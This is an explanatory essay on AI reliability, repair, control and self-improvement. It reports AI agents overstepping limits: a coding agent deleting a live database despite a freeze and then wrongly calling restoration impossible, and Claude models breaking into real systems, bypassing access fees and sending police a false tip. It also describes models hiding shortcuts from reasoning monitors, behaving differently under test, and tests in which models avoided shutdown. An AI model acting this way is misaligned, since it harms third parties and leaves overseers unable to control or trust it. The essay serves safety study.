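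The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. The date fault depended on the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these and Olmo's for the rest produced the fault, and swapping the two removed it. For blackmail, 540 role-play prompts had the same effect. But when they dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, almost nothing changed.

The researchers had found examples that were enough to cause a fault, but deleting those examples didn't remove it. Milder forms of the behaviour elsewhere in the data may have had the same effect, or the model may have inferred a general character from the remaining answers. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right, and they still don't know exactly which examples were responsible. In an ordinary program, deleting a faulty line doesn't cause the neighbouring lines to produce the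 same fault. Replacing the bad answers with good ones helped, so developers can sometimes repair a model without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

### When a repair hides the fault

Developers usually repair a model by training it further. Pan and colleagues, who adapt reliability engineering to AI, treat retraining as the equivalent of a repair. Retraining has side effects on other behaviour, and it may remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault itself.

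Google gave an example in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. It was a small run and no part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

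| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the repair by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end and left out about 46, roughly four times as many.

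In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model in the other run from mentioning them. The penalty may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since training by reward often teaches those anyway. OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. Naru News reports that after OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning for discussing tricks, the model kept using them, though less often, and stopped mentioning them. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

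A programmer can make the same mistake by deleting an error message and leaving the error, but would normally know that the error was still there. Training makes whatever changes raise the score, so if developers train on the same sign they use to check the repair, the sign is no longer evidence that the repair worked.

Some repairs do seem to work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. For most users, making a fault much rarer is nearly as good as eliminating it. But the rate has to be measured by observing the models, and it is useful only if they behave the same way when nobody is checking.

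### Whether a test is a sample of use

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they can collect far more trials than aircraft makers can. A million test conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. That limit holds only if the test conversations are like a random sample of the real ones, and if somebody can tell when an answer is wrong.

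A failure rate is an average over some mix of tasks, and nobody can say in advance what mix an AGI will receive. Its operators could sample last month's tasks to learn something about next month's, provided the work stays similar, but they couldn't state a failure rate for "any intellectual task".

A system may also behave differently because it is in a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that did this. The software recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, and how long the engine had been running, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed. The cars would have kept passing further laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring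 equipment on board.

People at Volkswagen and its suppliers had to write that software deliberately, but a language model may learn what tests look like from its training data, without anyone programming it to. Google DeepMind also measured how often its Gemini models seemed aware that they were being evaluated. Models that had gone through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning seemed aware about as often as the finished products.

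A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse because of it. In 2025 Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognising tests in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so recognising tests had been improving its results at least a little. But Google DeepMind thinks Gemini often chose blackmail in the contrived test because it tends to role-play, and a model that role-plays in an obviously fictional scenario may do things that it wouldn't do to a real person.

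Testers can take measurements in ordinary conditions, as the West Virginia researchers did. When comparing training stages, Google DeepMind ran its models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, which should be much harder to recognise as a test. This method can show behaviour that ordinary prompts bring out, but not what a model would do with a real chance to cause irreversible harm, because testers have to simulate that chance and the model may detect the simulation.

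### Learning from wide use

Optimists reply that laboratory tests matter less than they used to. Millions of people use a new model within days, so users find its faults early, and the company can correct the model for everyone at once. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, rely on a version of this argument in their plan for AGI safety. They assume that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so developers can test their methods on each generation of models and discover wrong assumptions.

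The optimists' case is stronger for software with many users, because they encounter faults that testing misses. Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in large software products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. No test laboratory would find many of those, but a billion users would encounter each one about 200,000 times a year.

This process worked in 2025, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o on 25 April and it began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests had gone well, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users complained within days, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, an account of a meeting of AI safety researchers, describes the flattery as severe enough to force a rollback. With the Therac-25, by contrast, ten months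 passed between the first accident and the discovery of a software fault, and AECL told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses.

Wide use exposed GPT-4o's flattery quickly because users could see it. They are less likely to report a plausible error in a tax calculation, or a program that passes its tests by a shortcut the model didn't mention. Even though the woman in Yakima had a visible burn, her hospital recorded the cause as unknown for about a year. As models take on work that their users can't check, more of their faults will probably be hard to see, and having more users won't help if none of them can recognise the fault.

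The process also needs early failures to be small enough to recover from. When OpenAI's chatbot became too flattering, it gave bad advice for a few days, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. But updates don't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded, or undo what an agent has already done. If a fault appears only when a system controls something important, a billion harmless conversations won't reveal it, and the first failure may do serious damage. Gradual progress, which Shah and colleagues assume, helps if earlier, weaker models show the same fault in a milder form. It doesn't help much if those models never had the opportunity to show it, or if a model behaves well only while its operators can correct it.

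## Control

Repairs help only if people can hold a system in check until they have made them. Control over software consists of at least four separate powers:

- **Stopping:** people can make the system cease acting.
- **Undoing:** they can reverse what it has already done.
- **Limiting:** they can restrict what it is able to reach, such as files, money or other machines.
- **Changing:** they can alter it so that it behaves differently next time.

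The owner of an ordinary program on a single computer usually has all four. On Unix-like systems, an operator can send a kill signal that a program can't intercept or ignore, because the operating system ends the program without running any more of its code. Backups restore lost files, permissions keep a program out of other people's folders, and a programmer can edit the source code. None of this requires the program to do anything. AI models run on the same operating systems, so a data centre's staff can end one in the same way. Control has mostly failed when a program had already spread to machines its author didn't own, or acted faster than its owners could work out what was wrong.

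### A worm and a trading firm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, onto an internet of roughly 60,000 computers. It got in by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common network software. Morris meant it to go unnoticed and did not write it to delete anything. When the worm reached a machine, it checked whether another copy was already running there, and if so, one of the two would usually quit. Administrators could have blocked the worm by running a fake copy, so Morris had it ignore the result of the check one time in seven. This was far too often, and machines filled up with copies and slowed to a standstill. The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, but no one made an actual count.

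Morris had not built in a way to stop the worm after releasing it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Administrators could clear a machine by restarting it, but a neighbouring machine would then infect it again. Some disconnected their computers, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from the fixes that programmers were sending over the network. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction, dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

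Knight Capital's faulty trading software never left the company's own servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened:

1. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
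2. A counter told Power Peg when it had filled an order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg without it.
3. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. On 1 August that flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

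Knight's router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

All four powers failed at Knight. It had no procedure for halting the router, which kept trading while staff looked for the fault. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there as well. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

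Both programs got out of control without aims of their own, so an AGI could too. But simple precautions would have prevented much of the damage. The SEC thought Knight could have avoided its loss altogether if a written rule had required a second person to check the installation.

### Why a planner might avoid being stopped

The worm's evasions were Morris's ideas. Those who think AGI differs in kind from past software expect it to come up with evasions by itself. Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

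1. An AGI will plan towards goals.
2. Being stopped usually leaves a goal unachieved, so plans in which nobody stops the system tend to score higher.
3. A general system can represent its operators, its off switch, and what would lead them to use it.
4. It will be able to do something about it.

Critics raise a serious objection to each of these arguments, which is that trained systems may have no stable goal. A language model can take on different characters and work for different users in turn. Its apparent goals may be habits that hold only in situations resembling its training. If so, an AGI is unlikely to protect a single ambition for years. But the arguments don't require a goal that lasts that long. An agent has a goal while it is working on a job, and anyone who tries to stop it halfway will have to deal with that goal, even if the agent would soon have dropped it.

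Whether a system has a reason to resist being stopped depends on its goal. Someone who wants to work until five and then go home has no reason to resist being sent home at five. Omohundro and Bostrom claim that most goals give a system a reason to stay running, but developers don't choose goals at random, and they could choose ones that include accepting correction. This is a good objection if developers can specify such a goal and train a system to have it, but both are difficult.

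The premise about knowledge is the hardest to deny. A chess program can't defend its power cable because nothing in it represents anything beyond the board. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of off switches and of people deciding to use them, and an agent that administers computers will find its own process in the list of running programs. Knowing about a switch doesn't imply interfering with it, but in tests in 2025 several companies' models sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, according to The Jerusalem Post.

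Even a highly intelligent system can do little to stop its operators from unplugging it unless it can reach other machines or influence people. Its ability to do either depends on the access people give it, and a system without any access would be of little use.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) gave a name to the property of accepting correction. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, even though a simple planner would have reasons to stop them. The paper also requires that the system not deceive or manipulate its operators. The system should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault, and when it modifies itself or builds other systems, it must preserve the operators' power to correct it.

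A small example shows why this is hard to write down. Suppose a machine has one goal for normal running and another, to shut down safely, that takes over if somebody presses a button. If it expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, it prefers that nobody presses the button and has a reason to hide anything that might lead someone to press it. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 20, the machine prefers to be shut down and has a reason to alarm its operators until they press the button.

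Armstrong proposed adding exactly the difference, here 7, to the shutdown score, so that the machine's expected score is 10 either way. The machine then gains nothing by preventing or causing the press, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. If the wire corrodes, repairing it doesn't raise the score. If the machine writes a second program to help with its work, making that program stop when somebody presses the button doesn't raise the score either. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

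Their machine has an explicit formula for its goal, which trained systems lack. Developers instead use examples and written guidelines to train a model to accept correction. This avoids having to find the formula, but developers must then find out whether a model that learned to accept correction in chats will also accept it when working as an agent. Training of this kind has often failed to carry over.

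### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has its own reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) studies this with a machine that is considering an action. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans and let them decide whether to stop it.

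Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the person knows which case is the real one, they will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so letting them decide is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The extra 4 is the expected loss that the veto prevents. A machine that disabled its switch would be throwing this away.

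The advantage of letting the person decide depends on the machine's uncertainty and the person's judgement. Let p be the probability the machine assigns to the action being good, and e the probability that the person decides wrongly, which is the same whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is then worth 20p − 10, and letting the person decide is worth 10p − 10e.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | How often the person is wrong | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide |
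|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | Never | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | Never | 10 | 10 |

When p, the machine's estimated probability that the action is good, is above one half, letting the person decide is better only if the person's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the machine's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. A machine that is 95% sure should accept a veto only from somebody who errs less than 5% of the time, and a machine that is certain gains nothing from anybody's veto.

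Asking people who approve everything is worth 2, the same as not asking, because they allow both the good action and the bad one. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people like them also approved every good action, asking them would be worth about 2.5.

A machine that ignores a person because it is certain does harm only if it is wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine can become confident of something false, and disregard the switch, if it starts with a mistaken idea of what people might want. Yudkowsky has argued that the deference is temporary in any case, since a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further use for their corrections. The game also assumes that the machine wants what is best for the person, which is much of what the designers of a safe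 AGI are trying to achieve. It does give an argument against building machines that are sure of their goals, but it doesn't give operators a switch they can rely on when the machine's values have come out wrong.

### Control as ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this discussion puts too much weight on the machine's goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome and assign no probabilities to it.

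*AI as Normal Technology* proposes borrowing methods of control from earlier technology. Under least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something breaks, as a train's air brakes come on when they lose pressure. A circuit breaker cuts off activity that crosses a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. In an audit, people examine the records afterwards. A summary of the paper adds monitoring and formal verification. A circuit breaker tied to Knight's $2 million limit would have ended the episode almost at once. These methods strengthen three of the four powers, but to undo what a system has done, people still need backups or a counterparty willing to cancel the trade.

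Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the premise about ability. They argue that people owe their power to their tools rather than to raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" confuses what a system can do with the power it has over its surroundings. They also do not expect a machine with dangerously literal goals to get far. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a more important job. This argument works for a machine that shows its faults early, but it does not address Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the machine behaves well because it is still weak.

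The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's impact may well arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technology or that people can control it without new breakthroughs. She or he accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, though for nearly the opposite reason. Others have pointed out that people don't wait for proof of reliability before giving AI access to things that matter. Many users of coding agents, for example, switch off the permission checks.

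The disagreement narrowed in November 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up until people lose control. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be one if it came in the near future. They also agreed that the problem of aligning AI with human intentions was unsolved and that AIs should not control critical systems. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence." But by their own account, their thesis that AI is a normal technology is mainly a forecast about systems weaker than those Karnofsky was asking about.

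### Agents that got round their limits

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent in capital letters to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that this was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

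Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in the model's input, and nothing enforced it, because the agent still had permission to write to the database. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans but not change anything. These are least-privilege measures in written software, and they work whether or not the model follows instructions.

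Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were harder to notice. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

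Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing somebody who matched "the description", though the site gave no description of a suspect. Police told reporters that they didn't know about the tip until Anthropic informed them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

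Anthropic had twice before disclosed more serious incidents, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fortune (2026) reports that 15 real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, and that Claude obtained and used that company's credentials.

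Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but missed a fourth. It dated from January, and staff came across it in August while assembling records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In that session, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a company's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. The model stopped only when it used up its token budget, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

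| Incident | What ended it | What people could undo | When anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Nothing; the command finished | The data, which Lemkin restored | Soon afterwards |
| Malicious package | The package was online for about an hour | Credentials can be replaced, but the package had already run on 15 systems | In a review of transcripts that began in July 2026 |
| January intrusion | The token budget ran out | Settings and passwords, but not the reading of private data | August, about seven months later |
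| False police tip | Nothing; the model sent the form | Nothing to undo, since the tip never reached detectives | 28 September, 72 days later |

Nobody stopped any of these incidents while it was happening. The January session ended at a fixed limit that worked with nobody watching, which Knight's router lacked. Anthropic had such limits, but it also had an internet connection that it thought was switched off, and least privilege works only if the settings that enforce it are correct. Its broader search of about 481 million transcripts later found no other incident as serious as the four. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the October report doesn't give the share of runs in which the milder behaviour occurred, so nobody outside the company can tell how common it is.

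These incidents give little support to the idea of an AI with ambitions of its own. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins, the models only tried to solve the exercises they had been given. They didn't hide what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it also reported that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway.

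But the incidents also differ from Knight's. A written program that lacks permission to open a file normally reports an error and stops, unless a programmer has given it something else to try, whereas Claude looked for another way in. When Claude Mythos 5 found that a state agency charged for access to a database, it took an access token from the agency's public dashboard and ran its queries without paying. Nobody had written that step, and the model took it to finish a statistics project, which required no lasting goal. Anthropic calls this tendency "persistence". Being switched off would also prevent an agent from finishing its task, so the first two premises of the argument about planners look more plausible than they would if the models had given up. None of the reported cases involved a model resisting its operators' attempt to stop it.

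Anthropic is changing how it trains its models, but it acknowledges that alignment training isn't yet enough by itself and has also turned to the sort of engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic built further tooling, which blocked every case in the report in testing. That was the minimum to expect, since Anthropic already knew those cases. The SEC had criticised Knight for responding to earlier errors with changes that would prevent only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Anthropic went further by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the new monitoring was reliable.

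## Software that improves software

For nearly as long as people have written programs, they have used other programs to help. Karnofsky found this history reassuring. In June 2011 he told Tallinn that he had heard only one explanation of why AGI must work differently from past software. The explanation was that AGI might come about by rewriting its own source code, and that this process would be "unstable and unpredictable" in a way that using software to help write better software had never been. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him as writing a year later that self-improvement did not seem "to have led to many 'explosions' in software so far". He was claiming both that improvement had been gradual and that people had directed it.

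In his correspondence with Karnofsky, Tallinn gave two replies. He thought developers would use early versions of an AGI to help build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own code. He also pointed out that software teams are always looking for programming talent, so a team whose unfinished AGI could program would use it to program.

Karnofsky agreed with much of this. He expected teams to ask an AGI in development how it could be improved and consider its suggestions, or to build specialised programs that improved particular parts in a loop. But he couldn't see how a program less intelligent than a person could rewrite itself, without help, until it was more intelligent than a person.

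Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about how much room for improvement to expect. Karnofsky argued that evolution had developed human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, so even a much smarter machine might need a long series of experiments to do better. Tallinn answered that human thinking is recent in evolutionary terms, and that evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning. He argued that a different kind of mind, such as one that could follow extremely long chains of inference, should find easy improvements. Karnofsky gave both outcomes a substantial probability.

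### Why earlier loops stopped

A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code. Programmers had compilers that did this by around 1960. Suppose they add a feature to a compiler that makes every program it translates run 20% faster:

1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The resulting compiler produces faster programs but runs at the old speed.
2. This compiler translates the same source code again. The result produces faster programs and also runs 20% faster itself.
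3. A third translation gives the same file as the second.

GCC's developers use the third step as a test. They build the compiler three times and compare the last two versions, and a difference means something is wrong. The loop stops because a compiler's speed doesn't affect what it produces. Someone has to think of another feature before the compiler can produce better translations. In the 1990s the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, half in jest, that compiler research doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year.

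Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could change the rules it used to find improvements. His earlier program, AM, had used about 240 rules of thumb to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM rediscovered prime numbers, then produced less and less of interest. Lenat thought this was because its rules stayed the same while its subject matter changed, so he built Eurisko to study and modify its rules too.

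In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of a space-battle game. The fleet, mostly small, slow, heavily armed ships, won. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again the next year. He had reviewed the program's output as it ran, and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Eurisko's changes to its own rules were less successful. Lenat found that one new rule had quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable, an early case of reward gaming. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had done well because its mathematical definitions were very short pieces of code. A small random change to a short definition often gives another meaningful one, while changes to longer definitions mostly give nonsense. Lenat came to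 think that programs like Eurisko lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Most of this history comes from Lenat, who never released Eurisko's code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses the language model Gemini to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores the changes, and the best ones become the starting point for more. AlphaEvolve made one set of routines used in training Gemini 23% faster on average. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the routines had taken up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of improvement took months.

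### Adding up the rounds

A simple model shows what separates a loop that stops from one that doesn't. Suppose the first round of improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − r). If r is 1, every round adds one unit and the total is n.

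| r | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

When a compiler translates itself, r falls to zero as soon as the compiler has sped itself up. Eurisko went further, but each set of changes to its rules led to fewer useful changes, so its r was also below 1.

The record of past software therefore shows that r has been low. It is much weaker evidence that r will stay low, because the causes were specific to those programs. Compilers needed people for every new idea, and Eurisko ran out of good ideas. A program that is as good as its developers at thinking of ways to improve itself doesn't have the compilers' limitation. It may also be hard to estimate r from early results. After three rounds, the total is 2.7 if r is 0.9 and 3.3 if r is 1.1, a difference that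 would be hard to measure.

Growth without a limit isn't necessarily fast. If r is 1 and each round takes a year, progress is steady. Karnofsky also pointed out in 2012 that people could run a tool AGI through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and then stop. Even with r at 1.1, ten rounds give a total gain of only about 16. But this would be safe only if people chose the number of rounds well and could judge the system that came out of the last one.

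A more realistic model has to include the research behind each improvement. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. Once AI does the research, better software supplies more of it. The critical value is again 1. Above it, each doubling takes less time than the last until software nears its physical limits. Below it, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer. They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves open whether the process would speed up or slow down.

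### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler on runaway improvement

Yudkowsky thinks r can pass 1 for a single AI system. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. As long as each fission caused, on average, less than one more, every chain reaction died out. Once the team added the last layer, the average reached 1.0006, and the reactor's output doubled about every two minutes. On this view, Eurisko's self-improvement died out because each improvement led, on average, to less than one more.

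The analogy shows that dozens of uneventful steps can come before a very different one. Such a threshold can also be predicted. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

Hanson expects improvement to come from many small contributions by different people and firms. If so, a project that improves its own tools still depends on the rest of the world for most of its progress, and r for that project alone stays well below 1. He still thinks change could be fast. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might double every week to every month once machines could do nearly all human work. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Even if r is below 1 for every company,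 it could be above 1 for all of them together.

Drexler, who expected general intelligence to take the form of many AI services, also rejects the idea of one system rewriting itself. He expects automation to speed up AI development, possibly without limit, because AI research is among the tasks people want to automate. But in his account, the improvement comes from many separate systems that design, train and test other systems, and none of them has to modify itself. He argues that as self-modifying agents became easier to build, they would also become less useful, since other systems could already do the work. Drexler accepts that r may be high, but disputes that a high r requires an agent outside human direction. Karnofsky similarly expected developers to ask an AGI for improvements and then consider its suggestions.

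Views on this may also depend on experience. Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering and former Microsoft software engineer, compared how fast various people in the debate expected an AI takeoff to be with how long they had worked in commercial software. Those with more experience tended to expect a slower takeoff. This is weak evidence, because Tomasik chose a small number of people and judged their views informally. The pattern may arise because programmers learn how long it takes to make large systems work, or because people who expect a sudden takeoff avoid careers in commercial software. Most of the participants' software experience was also with hand-written software, where people had to make each improvement.

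### More code than software

Two 2026 studies examine what happens when AI supplies many of the changes to ordinary software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

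The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. For the same study, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total app use.

A bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes can explain most of the difference. Suppose a release takes three days of work, one of them spent on coding. A 180% increase makes coding 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 0.36 days. The other two days don't change, so the release takes 2.36 days instead of 3, and output rises by about 27%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 50%. The one-third share is an assumption, but the example shows that a near-tripling of coding speed is compatible with 30% more releases.

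*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) identifies code review as one such bottleneck, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI agents added to the work of reviewers. After firms adopted the agents, reviewers took longer to check code, commented more, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

Research may be less constrained than commercial software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding had been half of the work and simply became eight times as fast, the bottleneck calculation would give 1.8 times the output. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa instead estimates

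8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

His formula assumes that researchers can use extra code in place of other work. For example, they might run eight quick experiments rather than spend a day deciding which one to run. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 in the bottleneck calculation, where each release needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and 1 in Kwa's formula. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is closer to the bottleneck calculation. But they studied software developers in general, and a company with automatic tests for its models may be able to replace more of the careful thought with trial and error.

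### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about AI improving AI comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

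Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

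Scores on well-specified tasks can also rise faster than usefulness. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes AI agents wrote that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Twice the progress on benchmarks may therefore mean less than twice the progress in practice, just as 180% more commits meant only 30% more releases.

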